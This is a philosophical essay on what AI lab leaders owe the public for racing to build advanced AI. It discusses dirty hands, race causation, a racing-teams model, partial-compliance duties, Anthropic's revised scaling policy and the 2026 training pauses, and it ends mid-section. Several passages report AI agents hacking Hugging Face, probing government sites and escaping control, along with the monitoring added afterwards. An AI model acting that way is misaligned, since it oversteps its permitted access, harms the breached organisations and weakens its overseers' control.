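Walzer describes three models of how people with dirty hands should live with what they have done. In the first, Machiavelli's ruler must learn "how not to be good". He lies and kills to found or reform a state, and if he succeeds, his reward is glory. Machiavelli never explains what he should feel or owe. The equivalent in AI would be a founder who expects nobody to complain once AI has cured cancer. Walzer replies that the victims may forgive a successful politician, but "history has no powers of absolution". If advanced AI turns out to be safe, the people it endangered may decide to forgive the labs, but the labs can't forgive themselves on those people's behalf.

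Max Weber's politician is a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul to do his job and suffers for it from then on. Walzer values this self-knowledge but distrusts the suffering, because the hero alone decides how much of it is enough. A reputation for anguish can also help a business. CBS News reported that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers to help his company, though he says his concerns are genuine. Outsiders can check what he gives up, though not how troubled he is.

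Walzer takes his third model from *The Just Assassins*, a play by Albert Camus about Russian terrorists who kill and are then ready to be executed. He finds this model the most attractive of the three, though exaggerated, and compares it to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the penalty. The model makes everyone consider what penalty would fit the crime, but usually nobody is in a position to impose one.

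Sometimes a court can. Eggert mentions Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, who in 2002 ordered officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture because he feared for an 11-year-old boy's life. A German court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning and a suspended fine. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels have criticised punishing people for doing what they had to do. That objection is much weaker against making them pay for the damage, since the hiker pays for the furniture without being punished.

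### What AI leaders have admitted

Anthropic makes the fullest admission in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave and why. It writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and describes its own strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. It concedes that competition, limited time and immature science affect its efforts to do right by Claude and the rest of the world, and adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

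This comes close to what Walzer asks for, because Anthropic explains its choice by the circumstances without using them as an excuse. The apology that follows is much narrower. If Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and is suffering costs as a result, Anthropic apologises to the extent that it is "contributing unnecessarily to those costs". It makes no similar apology to the public. The word "unnecessarily" also excludes necessary harm, which matters most to the problem of dirty hands. Causing needless harm is simply wrong, but someone with dirty hands owes an apology for harm that was necessary, as the hiker does for the furniture.

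Amodei makes a similar admission in his November essay. He writes that Anthropic has surely "made many mistakes" in managing the tension between leading the field and speeding it up, but that its record supports the overall strategy. A mistake is a choice that fell short of the best one, so his admission leaves open whether he thinks Anthropic owes anyone anything for the choices it got right.

Altman has said less about his own company's part. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* notes that he acknowledged in an interview that AI might escape human control. In Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he also warns against concentrating power over AI in a few hands and supports independent auditors. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes a statement that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes.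 These statements warn people about a danger but contain no admission of having wronged them by exposing them to it.

### Paying the debt

When a lab's models have broken into other companies' systems, the lab can compensate those companies in the ordinary way, because they are known and their losses can be measured. Compensating everyone for being put at risk is much harder. If a lab with $50 billion in revenue shared a tenth of it equally among eight billion people, each would get about 60 cents, which few would accept in return for even a small chance of being killed. Nor could anyone pay compensation after human extinction. A lab would do better to spend the money beforehand on protecting people, such as through defences against engineered diseases, and to let people outside the company decide how to spend it.

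Giving up gains is simpler. Founders can give away what they earned beyond what the lab needed, and the lab can sacrifice revenue or part of its lead when safety requires it. Amodei says Anthropic has often done the latter. Such sacrifices count for more when somebody else can check them and when the company would not have made them anyway for commercial reasons.

Submitting to outside judgement comes closest to the model that Walzer draws from Camus. Anthropic announced in October that it could not veto reports by the outside evaluators it has let in, though it could require narrow redactions. Karpf doubts that this is real oversight. He argues that supervisors can sit inside banks because governments require it, but that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and may hope to work there one day, could end up like Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Amodei now proposes legislation that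 would include embedded evaluators, which would answer part of the objection. Anthropic would still need to accept findings it disliked, including that it should not be competing.

An apology normally comes with a promise not to do the same thing again. A leader who is right to keep competing cannot make that promise, but can still change their conduct without closing the lab. They can compensate people they harm, give up private gains, accept decisions made by outsiders and try to make the race unnecessary. A leader who admits the wrong but does none of these things has been honest, which helps people protect themselves, but still owes almost everything they owed before.

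## Responsibility for starting or speeding up the race

When a new lab opens or releases a striking product, its rivals hire more people, spend more and work faster. A founder blamed for this can reply that nobody forced the rivals to react, and that each company should answer for its own models.

### When a rival's choice breaks the chain

The best-known form of this reply comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who argued in a 1959 book that a free, informed and voluntary act by someone else breaks the chain of causation between an earlier act and a later harm. In the 2005 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*, Honoré defends the rule with the example of a student who passes an exam. The student could not have passed without a parent, a teacher, a doctor and whoever paid the grant. If the success belonged equally to all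 of them, it would no longer be specially the student's, and the same is true of failures. Likewise, if OpenAI had to answer for everything Google built in response to ChatGPT, Google's models would be as much OpenAI's doing as Google's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall to free inmates, knowing that it will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A passing stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion, and the guard dies. Under the usual doctrine, the bomber did not legally cause the death, even though he foresaw it.

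But a later act breaks the chain only if the later actor acts freely, is seriously at fault, and does not act from a motive that the first person supplied. The stranger had his own reasons for lighting the fuse, whereas a lab that speeds up because a competitor has just overtaken it has a motive that the competitor supplied.

Under these conditions, the excuses for starting the race also conflict with the excuses for joining it. A joiner may claim that it had no real choice, which passes responsibility back to whoever started the race, but a starter may claim that its rivals chose freely. Most of today's labs have been both, so a lab that uses both excuses has to explain why it had no choice when its rivals did.

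Some courts ask instead whether the first person could have foreseen the later act. As a moral test, this is too broad. A restaurant that cuts its prices can foresee that a competitor may save money on hygiene, but few people would blame it if the competitor's customers got food poisoning. Under a narrower test, the first person is responsible only if the harm was of the kind that made the first act wrong. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it may explode. If the can instead cuts a bystander's toe and he bleeds to death, his death falls outside that risk. A main reason to hesitate before founding an AI lab is that it may make others hurry, as Jaan Tallinn feared when he invested in Anthropic. A disaster at a hurried rival is therefore the kind of harm that the founder risked.

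Courts have ruled on who is responsible for deaths in car races. In *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), two drivers were racing on a rural highway in Pennsylvania when one tried to overtake, crossed the centre line and died in a collision with a truck. The court held that the other driver's conduct was not the legal cause of his death. The Court of Special Appeals of Maryland held in 1995 that any driver in a drag race may be guilty of manslaughter if a third party dies, whichever car hit the victim. In *People v Hart*, a New York case, a racer convicted as another driver's accomplice argued that he had withdrawn before the fatal accident, and the court rejected the claim. One way to reconcile *Root* with the Maryland rule is that the man who died in *Root* had chosen to race. Most of the people whom AI puts at risk have not chosen to take part in the AI race, so they are more like the third parties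 in the Maryland rule.

Responsibility can also fade with distance. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for almost everything that has happened in modern Europe, but nobody blames him for those events. Each decision that a rival makes for its own reasons weakens the link between the person who started the race and what follows. After ten years of such decisions, that person may be responsible for the race's existence, but hardly for a particular test that a rival skipped last month.

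### A model of racing teams

How strongly one team's entry affects the others depends on what they have to gain by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

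A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is small, skimping on safety improves a team's chances of winning more than skill does.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.6. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.6, so it gains 0.006. But its AI is also more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

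If a third team enters, each team expects to win only a third of the time. Each therefore loses less by being careless, so all three cut their safety to one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. In general, when no team knows anything about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. The table gives the result for other cases, with *µ* still at 1.

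| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but an extra team can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because teams that know where they stand can see when skimping on safety would help them win.

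This last finding seems to count against openness, such as OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity losses. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can coordinate their pace, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Publishing progress may therefore help labs that are trying to stop racing, even though it may be dangerous among labs that intend to race.

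The third team in the example is no worse than the other two. Two times out of three, one of the original teams still wins, but with less safety than if the newcomer had stayed out. Hart and Honoré's rule would not hold the newcomer responsible in those cases, because the original teams chose to cut their own precautions. But a newcomer who understands the model knows before entering that they will do so. The model can't be used to determine whether an unusually careful newcomer would do better, because every team in it wants the same things.

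### What players did in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested whether people respond to rivals in this way. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and used 338 in the main analysis. They put the players in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize, but the more often it had chosen unsafe development, the more likely it was to suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback for a player who had always chosen unsafe development was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the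 group.

In the paper's main analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. In a simple version of that analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held.

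Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This effect was barely statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

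The researchers looked for both effects only after their predictions had failed. In their preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect of the rival's last move was smaller and fell just short of significance. The choices also build on one another from round to round, so we cannot conclude from the figures that one player's move caused the next.

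The laboratory game leaves out much of what matters morally. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt people outside the race. The game had only two companies, with no regulators and no reputations to lose. All the players faced a rival, so the experiment gives no evidence of how they would have behaved without one. If people reliably copy a rival's recklessness, their response is foreseeable, but it is still just as much their own choice.

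### Who provoked whom

DeepMind was founded in 2010, when few investors took general-purpose AI seriously, and Google bought it in 2014. In a 2015 email, later made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men and others founded OpenAI that December, so it began partly as a response to Google, justified by a version of the lesser-evil argument.

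In a book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how it came to bet on language models. Dario Amodei, who co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, argued that OpenAI should make its models bigger as fast as possible but delay releasing them, to allow time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 advanced chips when doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten a luxury. In January 2020, he and several colleagues published "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves as its size, data and computing power increase. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the paper.

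OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers elsewhere took notice. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged colleagues to pool their computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders refused. Meta's leaders were not interested either. In 2021, Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders responded by declaring a "code red" and merging their two AI groups into Google DeepMind. Meta and the large Chinese technology companies began to spend heavily on language models. Satya Nadella, the CEO of Microsoft, then OpenAI's main backer, told The Verge in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Someone who sets out to provoke a response can't claim that the other party acted for independent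 reasons. OpenAI has a better excuse, since it released ChatGPT as a research preview and its staff have said that its success surprised them. But they had already seen how researchers at other companies reacted to GPT-3.

### Whether the ideas were about to arrive anyway

Critics conclude that researchers who feared AI did much to speed it up. Besides scaling up GPT, Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published a method in 2017 for training AI on human feedback. They saw it as a step towards making AI do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into products people would pay for. Some critics guess that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

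The defence is that the main ideas were already widely known. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. So at least two other companies could have launched a chatbot at about the same time as OpenAI.

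Hao replies that the others lacked the willingness to spend. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a project without explaining what the product would look like and what it would be good for. Google had the money, the technology and a head of research who wanted to go ahead, but it held back until ChatGPT came out. This suggests that other companies could have followed the same path but would have started spending on that scale later. How much later is a guess, but even a few months would have given people more time to prepare.

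The claim that progress was inevitable is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's reason for going fast. Scaling up early could give OpenAI a long lead to use for making its models safe only if its rivals were not about to do the same. If they were only a few months behind, hurrying could gain only a few months for safety work, and it showed them what to copy.

These charges concern what Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Holding Claude back in 2022 counts in Anthropic's favour, whether or not Zarkesh is right that the company has since sped up the race. But Amodei cannot apply Hart and Honoré's rule selectively. He credits Anthropic when other companies freely copy its safety practices, so he should also count it against Anthropic when they freely copy its speed.

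### Talk of a race with China

Public statements can provoke a rival, as products can, which is why Rendall and colleagues worry about American talk of a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A Chinese official who read this would have a reason to recommend the same thing, even if the Americans had been wrong until then that China was racing.

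In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete hard because a healthy lead would give it room to slow down later and "get safety right". Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes China would not go to war to stop the United States from winning the race, and that an American government would want to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration.

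Talk of a race can also increase the danger even when it helps a country extend its lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. Suppose a country has a lead of 0.2 and *e* is 0.4, so its safety level is 0.5. If talk of a race helps it raise its lead to 0.3 but also raises *e* to 1, its safety level falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%.

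People who sincerely warn of a foreign threat on good evidence do nothing wrong, even if the warning makes the rivalry worse. But Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The American government has not always acted as though it believed in the race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. A lab leader who uses China as a reason to avoid regulation should have to produce evidence of the threat. If a careless claim helped bring about the race it described, the lab leader would share the blame, though China's leaders would still be responsible for their own decision to race.

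### Starters, joiners and front runners

In the model's simplest case, with *µ* and *e* at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, a team with no rivals takes every precaution. The second team to enter raises the chance of disaster by 50 percentage points, the third by 17, the fourth by 8 and the fifth by 5. The second team, which turns a single project into a race, therefore adds the most risk, and by this measure OpenAI did more to start the race than DeepMind did. Those who start a race also have a weaker excuse than those who join one, because they cannot say that it was already under way.

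Those who join a race usually know more than those who started it. In 2015, it was uncertain whether general-purpose AI was decades away. Musk announced his lab, xAI, in July 2023, four months after signing the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. A starter bears more responsibility than a joiner with the same knowledge, but a joiner who has seen how rivals respond and has publicly asked them to stop may bear more than a founder who could only guess. Google is still fully responsible for how it builds its models, even if OpenAI provoked it into hurrying.

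Leading a race brings a further responsibility. The Virginia courts upheld the felony racing conviction of Derek Doggett, a driver who had not let the other car pass. They rejected his arguments that his conduct showed no disregard for human life and that he had not caused the accident. A lab does not have to let a more reckless rival overtake it, and may make things worse if it does. But it should not treat staying in front as a reason to match every risk the rival takes.

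The leader is the only competitor that can add precautions without giving up first place. It therefore owes the public at least that much caution, and has to use its lead for safety instead of always trying to extend it. A small lead leaves little room for precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level in November 2026, and in the model a leader with no lead takes no precautions. The leader can still reduce hostility, for example by not exaggerating how dangerous its rivals are. In the model, with a lead of 0.2, halving hostility (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. A lab that says it needs to lead so that it can be careful should be able to name something it delayed while it was ahead, as Anthropic can with its postponed training run.

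## What a developer owes when rivals will not hold back

A lab can delay a model while it is ahead, and its rivals may still not follow. Suppose five labs could make the public reasonably safe by together giving up 100 units of speed and profit, or 20 each, but two refuse. Philosophers call this partial compliance, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* surveys recent work on it. The table shows what each willing lab would owe on three views.

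| Labs that refuse | Reciprocity | Fair share | Taking up the slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Two | 0 | 20 | 33 |
| Three | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Four | 0 | 20 | 100 |

### Nothing, 20 or 33

Suppose three labs are willing to hold back and two refuse. The argument for reciprocity, or holding back only if others do, is that restraint is a joint effort, and the labs that refuse exploit those that contribute. The two would also have less reason to join if they knew the others would hold back regardless. But the public never made a bargain with any of the labs. If the willing labs responded by giving up their restraint, they would put the public at risk, just as a lifeguard who stops watching the pool because a colleague has gone home puts the swimmers at risk. Even reciprocity doesn't clearly free the three willing labs from all restraint, since each still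 has two others to cooperate with.

In *The demands of beneficence*, the legal philosopher Liam Murphy (1993) argues that a duty to do good should not become more demanding because other people ignore it. In his view, each person must do as much good as possible, but need not sacrifice more than their fair share, which is what would be required of them if everyone complied. In a later book, *Moral demands in nonideal theory*, Murphy (2000) traces the complaint that morality asks too much mainly to the unfairness of requiring people who have done their own part to do other people's as well.

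An obvious reply is that the victims are not to blame for the shirkers either. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) points out that people in desperate need would suffer far more without help than the helpers would from doing a little extra. Suppose two children are drowning, and one of the two adults nearby walks away. On Murphy's principle, the other adult seems free to save only one child. In the labs example, the public would get 60 of the 100 units it needs.

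The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that we must take up the slack when others don't do their share. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees, but grants Murphy that this is unfair. Finley argues that shirkers wrong both the people they fail to help and the people who do the work for them, and calls the second wrong "burden dumping". The three willing labs would each give an extra 13⅓ units, so the two refusers would together owe them 40 units.

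As the bottom row of the table shows, this duty can become ruinous, and a lab that expects others to do its share has a reason to refuse. In *Taking up the slack*, David Miller examines such cases and objects that the responsibility stays with those who shirked it. People who share his doubts may still accept a humanitarian duty to do more. Stemplowska distinguishes this from a duty that others may enforce in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*. If a government can enforce duties against AI labs, it should start with the two labs that refused.

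Making up for a rival's lack of restraint is also harder than making up for a missing donation. One donor can replace another's $20, but a careful lab cannot make a rival's model safe by testing its own model twice. The figure of 33 therefore makes most sense for work one lab can do on another's behalf, such as safety research that everyone can use.

### Helping people or not harming them

Murphy's principle limits the duty to help people to a fair share, but the duty not to harm them has no such limit. If two of five factories on a river keep poisoning it, the other three can't justify resuming by saying they have already done their fair share.

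The misconduct of others can even make this duty stricter. Suppose a river can safely dilute 100 kilograms of a chemical a day, and each of five factories may release 20. If two factories release 50 each, the other three must release nothing, because anything they add will make people ill. They have a strong complaint against the two polluters, but it doesn't justify harming the families downstream.

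A frontier lab has duties both to avoid endangering people and to help them. Declining to train a model that it can't contain is an example of the first, and paying to defend hospitals against attacks by other labs' models is an example of the second. Suppose that 15 of each lab's 20 units are for not endangering people and 5 are for helping them. The two labs' refusals don't change what the others owe of the 15, so the views disagree only about the helping. Each willing lab then owes 15 units under reciprocity, 20 under Murphy's principle, and 15 + 25/3, or about 23, if the three willing labs must also do the refusing labs' share of the helping. The gap between the least and most demanding views shrinks from 33 units to 8.

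Labs can plausibly argue that restraint beyond ordinary care is generous when the risks are small, since every useful product carries some risk. But nobody would call Häggström's taxi driver generous for stopping at the lifting bridge, and other drivers shouldn't have to share the fare he loses. A lab that expects its next model to add a serious risk of catastrophe likewise can't justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals' behaviour. It would have to show that going ahead protects people from something worse, which is the lesser-evil argument again.

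### A Sunday drive

Climate ethics has a similar dispute. In a 2005 paper, *It's Not My Fault*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a petrol-hungry car just for fun. He accepts that climate change is a grave problem and that governments must act. But he argues that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the damage, and that none of the many moral principles he considers forbids it. He thinks his duty is to get governments to do their job, and that he may enjoy his drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal. A lab leader who races while asking for regulation could make much the same argument.

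Avram Hiller replied in 2011 that a small expected harm is still a harm. He drew on John Nolt's estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. Hiller argued that a single drive's share of this harm is about as bad as ruining somebody's afternoon, which it would be wrong to do for fun. His argument applies Parfit's reasoning about the nuclear engineer to a much smaller harm, and it seems right as long as a little more warming does a little more damage.

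Even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right about drivers, his argument does little to excuse a lab that trains a chatbot, and it fits the chatbot's subscribers better. There are more than a billion drivers but only a handful of frontier labs, so a lab is more like a large country, whose emissions cuts would reduce warming even if no other country made any.

The comparison with countries also shows how restraint by one party can fail. When one country burns less oil, the price falls and others burn more, an effect economists call carbon leakage. A lab that pauses may likewise lose customers and researchers to its rivals. If a three-month pause removed one percentage point of catastrophic risk and the rivals' gains added back 0.6 points, the pause would still lower the risk by 0.4 points. If the rivals were so careless that their gains added 1.2 points, the pause would raise the risk by 0.2 points.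 But if the pause also had a one-in-four chance of persuading a rival to stop, removing another full point, that chance would lower the risk by 0.25 points on average, and the pause would reduce the risk by 0.05 points overall.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic used an argument of this kind to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had described the old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it lacked those measures. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor recklessly approaching global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened this exception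 to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

The new policy does not commit Anthropic to pausing. The company still promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but it lists the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry. Its stated reason is that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

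Kaplan seems to think a lone pause would be useless, while according to the policy it could leave the world less safe. If a pause by Anthropic would make the world more dangerous, then its actions affect the danger, and it can't also treat the risk from its own models as something that would exist anyway.

Anthropic (2026) gave some reasons that don't depend on a rival being worse. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, says that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A lab has no duty to provide a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, but it can still choose not to build the model that needs it.

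Williams and Freund worry that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and Anthropic will not get the same reaction by reporting that the risk is too high while justifying a release. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks and might now weaken them. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also criticises the loss of hard commitments but gives Anthropic credit for breaking them openly.

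The change also moves the burden of proof. In the example of the five labs, it is as if Anthropic had promised 20 units but could drop to 10 if its rivals were careless, and now promises 10 but may rise to 20 if they are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax, but now it can do less until there is evidence that its rivals are careful, which suits a company that already distrusts them.

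A developer can promise to do more than its fair share, and a rival's refusal to hold back does not release it unless the promise was conditional. Anthropic's promise was conditional, but the condition was not prominent. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong recalls Anthropic employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment. Anyone who joined or defended Anthropic on that understanding has grounds for complaint, even if the new policy is better.

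### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, OpenAI paused some of its training. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

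Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By early September it had disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI paused again in late September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

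These pauses undermine the claim that no lab can stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice and was still level with Anthropic at the end of November. But the pauses were short and partial, so they can't show how far a year's halt would set a lab back. They also don't show that one lab's pause leads another to pause, because each lab was responding to its own accidents.

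For the same reason, the summer pauses were hardly contributions to a common effort. A lab whose agents have escaped must stop to fix the problem and can't ask its rivals to share the burden, just as a driver whose brakes have failed must stop to repair them even if every other car has bad brakes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that such "ad hoc decisions to slow down" are not enough, and that the labs need predictable pacing that others can verify.

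Anthropic's delay in November looks more like a contribution, since Amodei said that no incident had caused it. Waiting six weeks or more before pretraining could weaken the company's position against its rivals. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay the company would have needed anyway.

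Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve future models. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

Murphy's principle could justify the shorter wait, because it limits how much a lab must sacrifice, not how many days it must wait. Suppose waiting costs a lab $10 million a day if all its rivals wait too, but $40 million a day if it waits alone and loses customers. If every lab waited 60 days, it would cost this lab $600 million. The lab would lose that much in 15 days if it waited alone, so a 14-day wait would be nearly its whole fair share. This defence works only if waiting is a way to help people. If using a new model too early seriously endangers them, the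 lab has to wait until the model is safe to use, however much that costs.

### How a rival's refusal changes the duty

A lab has a weaker duty to hold back if doing so would achieve nothing because a rival won't. For example, if criminals can already download a rival's model for free and use it to write a certain kind of malware, withholding an equally capable model doesn't keep that malware from them. The lab should be able to name the published model and show that its own is no more dangerous. Expecting someone else to release such a model soon is not enough, because even a few months' delay could give hospitals and banks time to prepare.

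A rival's refusal can also increase a developer's duty, because each careful lab matters more when fewer remain. Suppose five labs look for a new danger, and each has an independent 50% chance of finding it. Together they have a 97% chance, and losing one lowers it only to 94%. If two labs have already stopped looking, the other three have an 87.5% chance, and losing one of them lowers it to 75%. Each remaining lab's search now adds 12.5 percentage points instead of about 3. Murphy would reply that this makes the work more valuable but doesn't make it fair to demand more of it. That may be right about extra searches, but it doesn't excuse a lab from the search it already owes.

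Rivals' refusal to hold back often changes only what a lab should do. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes that Anthropic pause capabilities work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause and ask the other labs to join. As evidence that this might work, it cites the response to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, after which the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute. Commenters replied that Anthropic could do this only once, that it would work better when more researchers at other labs were worried, and that resuming after three months without much progress would weaken the signal.

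If the commenters are right, Anthropic should save the pause for a better moment, but it should not keep as profit the money that a pause would have cost. It could spend that money on defences against its rivals' models, or on safety methods that those rivals can use without slowing down. It also has to stay able to stop, for example by not signing contracts that would bankrupt it if it did. A lab that decides against a $600 million pause and spends $5 million on defences instead has not done its duty, because it has kept the other $595 million.

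## The duty to seek mutual restraint

A lab can meet all of its individual obligations and still leave the public in danger, because its rivals keep racing. Some philosophers think that people who cannot prevent a harm alone must try to make it possible to prevent it together.

### A crowd on a bridge

The political theorist Elizabeth Cripps, in *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, imagines hundreds of people crowding onto a bridge that can hold only fifty. Its collapse may injure the children swimming below, or everyone on it. One person who steps off will not save the bridge, and nobody is organising the rest.

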